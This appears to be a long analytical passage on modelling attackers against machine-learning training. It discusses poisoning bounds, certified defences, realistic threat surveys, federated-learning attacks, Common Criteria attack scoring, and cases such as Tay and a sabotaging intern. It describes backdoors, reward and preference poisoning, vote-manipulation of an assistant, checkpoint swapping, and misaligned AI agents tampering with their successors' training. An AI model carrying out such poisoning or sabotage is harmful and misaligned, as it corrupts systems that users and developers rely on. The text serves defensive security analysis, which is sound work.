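A simplified version of the proof uses two possible rules that differ only on whether a particular drug is safe with alcohol. A model must learn the correct rule from labelled questions, a tenth of which ask about the drug. Of 1,000 honest examples, 100 concern the drug, all correctly labelled. The attacker adds 100 more with the opposite label, which make up 9.1 per cent of the new total of 1,100. The training data then contains 100 "safe" labels and 100 "unsafe" labels for the drug. It would be identical if the other rule were correct and the attacker had lied in the other direction, so no algorithm could tell the two cases apart, however much computing it used. Ten times as much data, poisoned at the same rate, would still be evenly split, with 1,000 labels on each side.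 If the model picks the wrong rule, it gets a tenth of all questions wrong.

The attacker's knowledge matters a great deal because a malicious attacker puts every false label where it will most affect what the learner learns. Random mislabelling at any rate below one half would still leave the correct label in the majority for every kind of question, and a learner can cope with it for many kinds of rule.

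The calculation also shows a weakness in any guarantee about average error. If only 1 per cent of questions concerned the drug, the attacker would need only about 1 per cent of the data to make the model's answer a guess. A backdoor trigger may never occur in honest data. The attacker can then choose how the model responds to the trigger while the error on honest questions stays at zero, so a limit on average error gives no protection against the backdoor.

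Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, shows that Kearns and Li's limit applies to models that must give a fixed answer to each question. A model that may answer at random can do better. In the example it could toss a coin whenever someone asks about the drug, which would bring its expected error down to 5 per cent. (A patient might not appreciate this.)

Blanc also covers the nasty noise model, in which a stronger attacker sees the whole honest dataset before choosing which examples to change. This attacker needs to flip only 50 of the 100 drug labels, or 5 per cent of the 1,000 examples, to produce an even split. The table, calculated from Blanc's formulas, gives the corrupted share at which 10 per cent error is no longer achievable in general.

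| What the attacker can do | Model gives fixed answers | Model may answer at random |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the examples that chance hands over | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| See all the data, then change any examples | 5% | 6.7% |
| See all the data, then change only labels | 5% | 10% |

A contractor who labels whatever arrives is like the attacker in the first row, and an engineer with access to the finished dataset is like the attacker in the second. The developer can raise the 6.7 per cent to 10 per cent by using a trustworthy sample of ordinary questions, even an unlabelled one, because the sample shows which questions the attacker has made too common or too rare.

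Statisticians use a related model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964. In Huber contamination the data come from a mixture

$$(1-\eta)P + \eta Q$$

where $P$ is the honest distribution and $Q$ is any distribution the attacker likes. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) explains that Huber's attacker can only add points and must choose $Q$ without seeing the honest sample. An attacker under strong contamination sees the sample first and can also alter or remove points, as in nasty noise.

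Researchers don't always keep to these definitions. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, say they use Huber's model for an attacker who corrupts a share $\eta$ of an agent's rewards. But their attacker sees each true reward before replacing it, and the adaptive version also sees the agent's past behaviour. Specifying only "Huber contamination" may therefore leave the attacker's knowledge unclear.

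Whether the budget is a fixed number of labels or a fixed share of them also matters. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who flips at most $C$ of $K$ preference labels. In a simplified setting, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the paper bounds the total loss from bad choices by one term that grows with $\sqrt{K}$ and another proportional to $C$. If the number of flips is fixed, the average harm per comparison shrinks as honest labels accumulate. If the attacker instead controls 1 per cent of the labels, $C$ grows with $K$, and the bound does not guarantee that the average harm will fade.

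### What a certificate promises

A certified defence against poisoning guarantees that a particular prediction would stay the same if an attacker had changed up to $k$ training examples in any way. In the best-known method, from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), the developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. A poisoned example affects only the model whose part contains it. At worst it moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two, so a lead of at least $2k+1$ votes is safe against $k$ such changes.

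The certified budgets are small. On CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, the method could certify half of the test images against an attacker who inserts or deletes up to nine training images. On an easier dataset, it could certify half against over 500 insertions or deletions.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extend the method to language models, where changing one word can alter every word after it. They distinguish stability, meaning the attacker can't change the output at all, from validity, meaning the attacker can't produce a specified harmful output. In their largest experiment, 500 small models, each trained on 100 of the 50,000 examples, vote on which software tool an agent should use. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to cause a wrong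 call. This is close to the most that 500 votes can guarantee. The ensemble picks the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a model without the extra training. On a single graphics processor, an answer takes 150 seconds, up from 0.3.

Results were weaker for preference data. With 20 models, the vote can certify at most nine changes. At that budget, plain voting guaranteed even the first token (a word or part of one) for only 10 to 46 per cent of prompts, depending on the model. A run-off between the leading candidates raised this to between 42 and 62 per cent.

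Ghitu and Wicker also attacked their 20-model ensemble with 10 per cent of the preference data poisoned. In the case where a single model did worst, the attack succeeded 48.9 per cent of the time against that model and 5.7 per cent against the ensemble. No certificate covers a budget of 10 per cent, so the strongest attack on the ensemble could succeed anywhere from 5.7 to 100 per cent of the time. The attack they used came from earlier work and wasn't designed to defeat a vote, so one that was would probably succeed more often.

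Part of the gap comes from the method's pessimistic assumption that one poisoned example lets the attacker control a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how each model would respond to flipped labels. In some cases this gives stronger guarantees with 10 parts than the usual method gives with 1,000.

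Like cryptographic proofs, certificates cover only the attacker they describe. Ghitu and Wicker's attacker knows the architecture, the data and the training settings, but can change only the training data for the stage in question. The guarantee doesn't cover an engineer who swaps the checkpoint, or a voter who watches each week's model and adjusts the next batch of votes. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, note that earlier certificates assumed an attacker who poisons the data once, before training starts. Their framework allows an attacker who reacts throughout training, but they have worked it out only for estimating an average and training linear classifiers, which are both far simpler than training an assistant.

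### When the strongest available attacker is weak

Certificates for large language models are too limited to rely on, so most of the evidence comes from attacks. Schwinn and colleagues point out that a failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness for text than for images. White-box attacks on image classifiers broke almost any undefended model, so when one failed, the defence was probably working. Text is harder to attack automatically, because an attacker can't change a word by a small amount, as they can a pixel, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Automatic attacks often fail even against undefended models, and people who write jailbreaks by hand do better. A test that gives an automatic attack full access to the weights can therefore be weaker than one in which a person types jailbreaks into a chat window.

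Nasr and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On a selected set of cases, their automatic search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues recommend using human attackers and telling them how the defence works. More capable models may have narrowed the gap since the comparison was made in 2025.

It has also become harder to check whether a test is strong enough. With images, researchers could remove the limit on how much an attack could change the picture and confirm that the attack then always succeeded, since it could replace the whole picture. Attacks on language models often have no such limit, and they still fail. Schwinn and colleagues suggest building test models that hide a key and reveal it only in response to a secret input. Researchers then know a successful attack exists, so if an attack doesn't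 find it, the attack was too weak. They acknowledge the objection that progress on such simplified problems may not carry over to real systems.

They also expected fewer independent re-tests than in the image era, because attacking large models takes a lot of computing and labour. Nasr and colleagues published their re-tests the same year, but their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A university group checking a company's claim usually has far less computing power and can often reach the model only through its public interface.

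## The case for modelling attackers as they are found in practice

Many security practitioners think they seldom face attackers as strong as those assumed in worst-case tests. The attackers they meet don't know the model's weights, can't send it thousands of queries unnoticed, and usually have an easier way to get what they want. A company that prepares for the attackers in research papers may pay for protection it doesn't need and neglect more likely attacks.

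In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) criticise the rules that Athalye and colleagues helped to establish. Under those rules, an attacker may query the model without limit, and a defender gets no credit for detecting the attack. Real attackers have to explore a system before they can exploit it, and thousands of odd queries are easy to spot. But all 31 defences against altered inputs in a widely used IBM toolbox filter the inputs or change the model rather than look for suspicious queries. Eykholt and colleagues argue that reviewers expect such defences to be nearly perfect while accepting attacks that rely on generous assumptions.

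Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a published attack on a hospital system that detects improper access to patients' records. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who wants to read a record and hides the request among others. The attack's designers assume this person has full access to the detection model. Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get it, since the IT staff would presumably run the model and a request to see it would look suspicious. A member of the IT staff might have access, but could bypass the detector. The designers also tested an attacker who knows only part of the access log. The success rate fell from 77 to 70 per cent for the target request, and from 100 to 25 per cent for the requests meant to cover it. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that even this attacker needs to know about 24,700 of a week's requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know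 of 140.

### Blurred logos and misspelled passwords

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines what attackers do to working systems. One of its cases is Facebook's spam defence, which has four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the last examines the content, using the kind of model that research papers attack. A blocked spammer can't tell which layer was responsible, and may get different responses to the same post. The usual black-box attack sends many queries and learns from the responses, so it would have to get past the layer that looks for automated activity.

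They also searched for gradient-based attacks among real phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 a commercial detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 uncertain cases to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about half of these, stopping when they had found 100 that someone might have designed to confuse the detector. The phishers had blurred or cropped logos, restyled company names and written "Passwrd" for "Password", none of which requires a gradient.

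Apruzzese and colleagues admit they can't rule out that attackers used gradients, because it is very hard to tell from a page how somebody made it. Their sample is also limited to pages that left the detector unsure, so the analysts would never have seen an attack that made the detector confidently accept a page.

Their third case is a contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page. The winners, two professionals, needed only 320 queries but finished on the last of the contest's 42 days. The fourth-placed team used 9,982 queries and had probably automated its work. A single contestant finished within 12 days, using 608 queries. A limit on queries would have stopped the fourth-placed team long before the winners, although the winners' attack may have cost more.

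The researchers then reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Only 20 per cent included experiments on real systems, and 27 per cent never mentioned cost. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may study attackers with perfect knowledge, but they want attacker models to cover both the machine-learning model and the system around it, and to estimate costs for the attacker and the defender. For the weekly-trained assistant, this would mean including the account checks, rate limits and spam filters that a vote must pass before it reaches the reward channel.

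### What outsiders can reach

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry in 2023. They asked, among other things, which parts of a system an outsider could reach.

| Part of the system | Outsiders can reach it | Outsiders can't reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
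| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Queries to the model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| The model's outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |

A third of respondents let outsiders send queries and see the outputs but kept the data and model private. About a quarter let them reach nothing, and only 1.8 per cent let them reach all four. The remaining respondents gave another answer or none.

Grosse and colleagues compared this with the attackers in published research. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers that Cinà and colleagues had surveyed, the attacker could alter between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data, and in the other three the attacker could alter more. An outsider who can't reach a company's data directly might still plant data in the public sources it uses. But 30.3 per cent of respondents used no public data, and another 20.4 per cent used it for less than a tenth of their training set. At most 10.7 per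 cent took between 10 and 30 per cent of their data from public sources, the range that most of the papers studied. Some companies took most of their data from public sources, although no single attacker is likely to control all of those sources.

Poisoners could also plant a backdoor in a model that others later fine-tune, and nearly half of the respondents fine-tuned a model that someone else had trained. Grosse and colleagues also found no sign that people who knew more about AI security worked on systems that gave outsiders less access. Business needs may have determined the level of access instead.

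The survey describes ordinary industrial AI much better than the training of a large assistant. Many respondents worked with small inputs, such as tables with fewer than a thousand columns, and the researchers excluded people who used only products such as ChatGPT. By contrast, a developer that trains on web text lets strangers contribute to the training data by design. The answers also cover only the routes respondents knew about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be larger.

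### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should leave their models as they are and protect the systems around them. Their reasoning starts from the fact that robust models tend to be less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose that a share $p$ of inputs are attacks, that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model makes errors on attacks no more often than on anything else. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

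$$c_a\,p\,(A - z) = c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

Here $A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy and $z$ is how much less accurate the robust model is. An error carries a loss of $c_a$ if an attacker caused it and $c_n$ otherwise. The left side is the loss the robust model avoids on attacks, and the right side is the loss its extra mistakes add on honest inputs.

If all errors are equally harmful, the equation reduces to $z = pA$. If a standard model is 95 per cent accurate and one input in a hundred is an attack, a robust model is worth having only if it keeps at least 94.05 per cent accuracy. Training the robust model may also take a hundred to a thousand times as much computing.

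The answer changes greatly if attacks do more damage than ordinary mistakes. If an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the robust model can give up 8.7 percentage points of accuracy and still break even. If it does a hundred times as much, the model can give up 48 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a fraudulent loan may cost far more than an honest misjudgement, and they recommend robust models in some cases, such as antivirus software, which attackers can install at home and take apart.

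They are more dismissive of poisoning, for which they judge $p$ to be about zero without having measured it. Besides, $p$ isn't fixed, because attackers choose the attacks that are most worthwhile to them. If a company drops a defence because nobody is attacking, attacks may begin.

Raff and colleagues propose instead attaching a cryptographic signature to every training example and its label, so that the developer can detect later changes and return to an earlier version. This requires few resources and would stop someone from altering stored labels undetected, but it would not stop a voter or contractor from supplying a false judgement. They mention this problem and suggest having several people label each example.

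### Weakening a poisoner along four dimensions

A developer that wants to rely on an attacker's ignorance or limited access needs to know how much difference each limit makes. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, proposed a way to test this. Their FAIL model describes an attacker along four dimensions, each of which a researcher can restrict separately:

| Dimension | What the researcher specifies |
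|---|---|
| Features | Which properties of each example the attacker knows the model uses |
| Algorithm | How much the attacker knows about the learning method and its settings |
| Instances | Which training examples the attacker has |
| Leverage | Which features the attacker can change |

Leverage covers the attacker's access, and the other dimensions cover the attacker's knowledge. An attacker with partial knowledge has to design the poison against a substitute model.

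Suciu and colleagues tested a poisoning attack meant to make a model misclassify one chosen input while working normally otherwise. The attacker could add or alter training examples but couldn't choose their labels. Against a detector of malicious Android apps, an attacker with full knowledge and leverage succeeded half the time, and never used more than 425 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the training set. When the attacker knew only 20 or 60 per cent of the features, success fell to at most 12 per cent. In a talk on the work, Suciu reported that hiding 90 per cent of the training examples from the attacker cut success by about half, and that studies which let the attacker change every feature overstate practical success by 36 per cent.

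Limited leverage also protected two other systems. One predicted which software flaws criminals would exploit, partly from posts on Twitter. An attacker who could post tweets but couldn't edit the official databases of flaws succeeded only 6 per cent of the time. The other system predicted data breaches from public signs of poor security. The attack on it succeeded 63 per cent of the time with broad leverage and 5 per cent with narrow leverage.

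Suciu and colleagues found that their attack on an image classifier worked better when the attacker could alter only part of each picture than when they could alter all of it. Suciu and colleagues think the smaller changes made the poison less conspicuous. But an attacker who can alter the whole picture can also leave part of it alone, so the unrestricted attack wasn't the strongest one available. For the same reason, Athalye and colleagues distrust a white-box test when a black-box attack does better. Restricting an attacker shows a researcher how one method performs under the restriction, and a better method might still perform well under it.

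Leverage is the first dimension to examine for the assistant's anonymous voter. The developer stops voters from writing responses, so this limit doesn't depend on what the voter knows.

### A quarter of a billion phones

The dispute over realistic attackers is most developed in federated learning. The clients that send updates to the central server may be phones, and an attacker who controls enough of them can spoil the shared model. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) noted in *Back to the Drawing Board* that leading attacks assumed control of up to 25 per cent of clients. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need about 250 million phones to control that share.

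Shejwalkar and colleagues, who included two Google researchers, consulted surveys and specialists and set much lower limits on the share of clients an attacker might control. The limit was 0.1 per cent for an attacker who only feeds false data to the app, and 0.01 per cent for one who breaks into the device and sends whatever update they like. For Gboard, 0.01 per cent is still 100,000 phones. At the team's estimate of $25 each, these would cost $2.5 million, and the attacker would also have to pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. The team points out that anyone with so many phones could make money more easily from stolen passwords or advertising fraud.

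Within these limits, attacks did far less harm than earlier papers had suggested. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, with no defence, false data lowered accuracy from 86.6 to 85.1 per cent and false updates lowered it to 82.9 per cent. This is largely because the server picks only a few clients for each round of training. If 0.01 per cent of clients are malicious and the server picks 50, about one round in 200 includes a malicious client.

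Shejwalkar and colleagues call even the undefended system highly robust. That seems generous, because false updates lowered accuracy from 85.4 to 76.4 per cent on a dataset of purchases. Their case for simple defences is stronger. When the server capped the size of each update, which takes very little computation, attacks within the limits lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point on any of the three datasets.

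They studied only attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy. A backdoor leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged, so these results don't show that a small attacker would fail to plant one. They also assumed that the service already keeps out fake accounts.

*MPAF* (2022) rejects that last assumption. Its attacker doesn't break into anyone's phone but registers fake clients, which need no genuine training data. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) gives such an attacker no knowledge of the defence or of other clients' data. The attack still made the model about as bad as random guessing, or worse, in 29 of 45 combinations of dataset and defence, though by default it used 240 fake clients against 1,200 genuine ones. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari and Choudhary (2024) describe an attacker between these two kinds, who breaks into a few real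 clients and uses their data to generate more data.

The number of malicious clients still matters a great deal. In *XFED* (2026), one attack on a defended system lowered accuracy by about 22 points when 5 per cent of clients were malicious and by 73 points when 20 per cent were. These results don't refute Shejwalkar and colleagues, because they rely on shares of malicious clients that those researchers had called unrealistic. How hard it is to add fake clients remains in dispute. A stranger could plausibly register 240 accounts with a small service that checks nothing, but would need 200 million to make up the same share of Gboard's clients. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) still finds unrealistic assumptions common in the field, and proposes an attacker whose clients know only one another's past updates.

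### Attempts on real training

People have also tried to interfere with real systems, although it is often hard to tell whether they changed what a model learned.

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users induced it to post racist messages. Raff and colleagues describe Tay as a system that kept learning while in use and that users poisoned. However, some of the messages only repeated words that users had told Tay to repeat, which requires no learning. The users clearly changed what Tay posted, but it is less clear how much they changed the underlying model.

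The clearest insider case is at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. The company denied online reports that the sabotage had affected 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said that its commercial products were unharmed. The intern had legitimate access and attacked the optimization channel. ByteDance's statement does not establish that the interference changed the behaviour of a released model.

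The evidence that planted text has an effect is weaker. In early 2025, jailbreak writers said that a DeepSeek model had been trained on instructions they had left in public code repositories. Even if the model followed those instructions, that wouldn't prove the claim, because it might have been easy to jailbreak anyway. A convincing test would compare it with a model trained without the text, and only DeepSeek could easily run that test. In January 2026, a campaign called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to serve corrupted material to AI companies' crawlers. The campaign is good evidence that people want to poison training data, but to show that it worked, someone would have to trace the material past a developer's filters and into a model's behaviour.

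These cases make it hard to put the probability of a poisoning attempt at zero. Raff and colleagues found no real example of poisoning, but they had excluded attacks that people carried out by hand, such as the one on Tay, which they named. A company whose chatbot has started praising Hitler probably won't care whether the attackers used gradients to design their inputs or wrote them by hand.

### The attackers nobody has seen

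One objection is that all this evidence comes from attackers who were caught. Everyone could see what Tay posted, but a successful backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears, so the attackers who plant one well are the least likely to appear in the evidence. The sample of phishing pages has the same bias.

Observed attackers may also have had no reason to try harder. Phishers blur logos because blurring works. If detectors learned to read blurred logos, some phishers would give up and others would find better methods, so their present methods depend more on present defences than on what phishers can do. Bleichenbacher's attack is a warning, since researchers had dismissed attackers of that kind as theoretical until he showed what one could do.

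Attackers' costs also change over time. Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in 2022 that the expensive part of such an attack was the engineering, not the mathematics. AI agents now do much engineering work, so a 2022 estimate is probably too high.

The objection is right about limits inferred from attackers' past behaviour, but it has much less force against limits that the system imposes. If a system prevents attackers from editing a database of software flaws, even clever or well-hidden attackers can't edit it unless they break in. A rule that counts one vote per paying customer limits them in the same way. The price of 100,000 phones is an intermediate case, because it limits unseen attackers as well as known ones but would no longer do so if someone found a cheap way to imitate a phone.

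A developer can therefore use the record of real attacks to decide what to fix first. But it should not tell customers that its assistant is secure just because nobody has attacked it cleverly yet. To support that claim, it needs limits on attackers that it can enforce and check, and a test against an attacker who fully exploits what those limits allow.

### How the two fields weaken an attacker

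When cryptographers assume a weaker attacker, they still prove a result for every strategy available to that attacker. Machine-learning researchers more often remove some of the attacker's knowledge or access and measure how well particular attacks still work. Certificates are the exception, and are more like cryptographic results than like other tests in machine learning.

| | Cryptography | Machine-learning security: tests | Machine-learning security: certificates |
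|---|---|---|---|
| How the attacker is weaker | Less computing time, fewer kinds of query, or a risk of exposure | Less knowledge, less leverage, or fewer malicious clients | A cap on changed training examples |
| What the result bounds | The attacker's chance of success, or of cheating undetected | Worst-case harm from below, through the best attack found | Worst-case harm from above |
| Whom the claim covers | Every attacker within the limits | Only the attacks that researchers tried | Every attacker within the cap |
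| What justifies the limits | Long experience with hard problems and the cost of computing; for access, the designer's knowledge of the system | Surveys, prices and incident records, or often just convention | Often the largest number the method can certify |

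## The case for grading attackers by the effort an attack takes

The laboratories that certify smartcards and other security products look for attacks that work, score the effort each one takes, and state what level of attacker the product withstands, rather than assuming a single attacker. A bank can then insist on chips that withstand the highest level, while a company with less to lose can accept a lower one.

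Most of the rules come from the evaluation manual of Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for certifying such products. A developer claims that its product resists attackers of a certain level, and an evaluator then plays an attacker of that level. The evaluator may use any attack that works, much as cryptographers leave the attacker's strategy open. But the evaluation doesn't produce a proof, so the certificate covers only the attacks the evaluator thought of.

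### Points for time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment

Evaluators call the effort an attack takes its attack potential. They give it points on five factors and add them up:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for a fortnight, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five, 17 for six, 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
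| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Knowledge of the target means facts about the particular product, from what anyone can read online to secrets that only a few employees know. The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access, how many copies of the product the attack uses up, and whether anyone would notice. If the window is too short for the attack to work, the evaluator gives no score and treats the attack as impossible. Attackers can often trade one factor for another, for instance by buying better equipment to save time.

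The total determines which claims the product can still make:

| Total | Attacker needed | Strongest attacker the product can claim to resist |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High |

If a developer claims resistance to High attackers and the evaluator succeeds with an attack rated at 21 points, the product fails. An attack rated at 25 points doesn't count against it, so even a product with the most demanding certificate may have a known weakness.

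Common Criteria gives no points for an attacker's motivation, explaining that motivation is hard to turn into a probability of attack and that the value of whatever the product protects is subjective. The developer considers motivation earlier, when deciding which level to claim, and so still has to estimate how often attacks happen, even though the evaluator doesn't.

### Why smartcard evaluators score an attack twice

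Smartcard evaluators in Europe use their own version of the method, set out in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. They score finding an attack separately from repeating it on another card, then add the two scores. People who rely on the cards need to know how hard the attack is for the first attacker and for everyone else once a script is online. Evaluators assume the second attacker has complete instructions from the first. ENISA calls this the worst case, since rival criminal gangs might not share instructions.

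Suppose an expert with specialised equipment takes three weeks to extract a key from a card, using public information and a handful of cards. Finding the attack earns 11 points. If the instructions let a merely proficient person repeat it in an afternoon with the same equipment, the repetition adds 9, for a total of 20. If each repetition needed the expert and three weeks again, it would add 14, for a total of 25. On the smartcard scale, a card with a 25-point attack resists Moderate attackers, but one with a 20-point attack resists only Basic attackers, so good instructions lower the card's rating by two levels.

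The repetition earns no points if the first attack reveals a master key that all the cards share, because the script can include the key. Similarly, all users of the weekly-trained assistant talk to the same model, so someone who poisons it once reaches everyone without repeating the attack.

### Grading the attackers themselves

Other researchers grade attackers instead of attacks. RAND (2024), a US research institute, studied how to prevent the theft of model weights and sorted attackers' operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals after money to well-resourced states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. OC5 covers operations comparable to 1,000 leading experts working for years with a state's infrastructure and a budget of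 up to $1 billion. Attackers in each category can do everything that those in lower categories can.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. For each one, experts estimated on a scale from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation in each category would be to succeed against an average technology company with ordinary security. The published scores are rough averages. Eight methods were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that isn't worried about states can leave out the defences against them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five categories for the theft of research ideas, with 44 methods. It works out what it would take to protect a given idea from a given category of attacker, and leaves the developer to decide whether that is worth doing.

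A single scale for ranking attackers suits outsiders better than insiders. RAND's OC3 category includes hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees, whose skills and access have little in common. RAND scores each attack method by the type of attacker in the category who would be best at it. The study also leaves out data poisoning, so its scores don't apply directly to attacks on training.

Banerjee and Aarne do consider attacks on training, and describe four kinds of attacker:

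| Attacker | Means | Deterrent | How likely they are to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-states | Large budgets, undisclosed software flaws, recruited employees | Diplomatic costs, sanctions | Most likely |
| Insiders | Legitimate access, knowledge of gaps in monitoring | Prosecution | Moderately likely |
| Misaligned AI agents (systems with goals their developers didn't intend) | Access to the training of their successors | Retraining or shutdown | Not yet capable when the report was written, but perhaps soon |
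| Terrorist groups | Small budgets, crude poisoning of public data | Prosecution, military retaliation | Moderately likely, with less chance of success than a state |

The table leaves out criminals who want money because Banerjee and Aarne think that corrupting a model takes a lot of effort for little return. Ransomware, or stealing the weights, would pay better. They mention one possible exception, in which someone makes a model overrate certain shares, buys them, and waits for investors to follow the model's advice. But the attacker couldn't be sure that investors would follow it, would have to time the purchases well, and might attract regulators' attention.

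### Scoring the voter and the engineer

The table below applies the Common Criteria points to two attacks on the weekly-trained assistant. The voter wants the assistant to recommend a particular product, and spends three weeks prompting it to do so and voting for the responses that do. The engineer spends three weeks training a poisoned model and replacing the real checkpoint with it. The scores are illustrative, and another rater could reasonably choose different ones.

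| Factor | Anonymous voter | Points | Engineer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks | 4 | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge | Public | 0 | Sensitive: how the company stores and checks its checkpoints | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: accounts are free and a ban costs nothing | 0 | Moderate: some weeks of access to the training systems | 4 |
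| Equipment | An ordinary computer | 0 | Specialised: enough processors to train a large model | 4 |
| Total | Basic | 4 | Beyond High | 25 |

Knowledge accounts for 7 of the 21 points that separate the attacks, more than any other factor. Knowledge, access and equipment together account for 15. These points measure how hard it would be for an outsider to obtain them, for instance by theft or bribery. The engineer already has all three through the job, so the score falls from 25 to 10, which is Enhanced-Basic. A developer that reported only the 25 would be telling customers that the swap is beyond even High attackers, although one of its own staff could do it in three weeks. The score therefore needs a statement of what the attacker has at the start.

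The voter's score also casts doubt on the low ranking of criminals. Banerjee and Aarne base that ranking partly on the technical skill an attack requires, and the voter needs almost none. They note that outsiders could shift a model's behaviour through thumbs-up votes without breaking into anything. A dishonest seller who would never try to infiltrate an AI company might well think a few weeks of voting worthwhile. How likely an attacker is to try an attack depends on the effort it takes, so it makes sense to score the attacks before ranking the attackers.

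Scoring also shows the developer what a defence would achieve. Suppose the developer counts votes only from customers who have paid for at least a month. The attack now takes about seven weeks, which earns 7 points. It also needs more than a month of access, which makes the window of opportunity difficult and earns 10. The total rises from 4 to 17, or Moderate. The voter could open a hundred accounts on the same day and wait only once, but would have to pay for all of them, and the table doesn't count money.

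### How much depends on the rater

Common Criteria describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators adjust them for different technologies. Certifiers have done so more than once. For example, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) has its own scoring table. A score of 25 therefore doesn't mean the same thing for every product.

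Raters can disagree even when they use the same table. The engineer needs several weeks to train the poisoned model but perhaps only an hour to swap it in. A rater who counts only the hour would give the window 1 point instead of 4. That would lower the total to 22, so an assistant that claimed to resist High attackers would fail instead of passing.

The manual's worked example has the same problem. Someone guesses a four-digit code at an unguarded terminal, which takes about 42 hours on average. The manual gives this attack 1 point, but it also describes the access as easy, which adds 1 point in the table and would make the total 2. Strictly, easy access means less than a day, so 42 hours should count as moderate, for a total of 5. All three scores fall in the lowest band, so the difference doesn't change the rating here, but 4 points can separate a pass from a fail higher up the scale.

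In smartcard certification, the developer and the laboratory argue over the score, and the certification body decides if they can't agree. This should make ratings more consistent, which helps customers compare products, but it doesn't show that the points measure real difficulty. RAND had a similar problem with its experts, who agreed fairly well about weaker attackers and much less about states. RAND also warns that the price of an attack is a poor guide to what a state can do, because states build their tools in advance and reuse them.

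Some certifiers doubt the smartcard method. O'Donoghue (2026) chairs a group that develops attack ratings at GlobalPlatform, an industry standards body. In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, he complains that evaluators apply the method to products it was never meant for, because few other methods are widely accepted. The method concentrates on physical attacks, and it counts how many cards an attacker ruins, which is irrelevant to an attack over a network. It is also poorly suited to attacks that combine several flaws. O'Donoghue describes an attack on a phone's protected software that needed four flaws. Finding each one scored only 6 to 8 points. An attack on training might also combine flaws, for instance by getting past the account checks and then misleading the AI critic.

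### When AI does the expert's work

Time and expertise can contribute up to 27 of the 57 points available, and AI is reducing how much of both an attack needs. HAWK, a digital signature method, was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The one researcher who worked with it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography, and mostly managed the project, for example by advising the model on how to keep track of its ideas.

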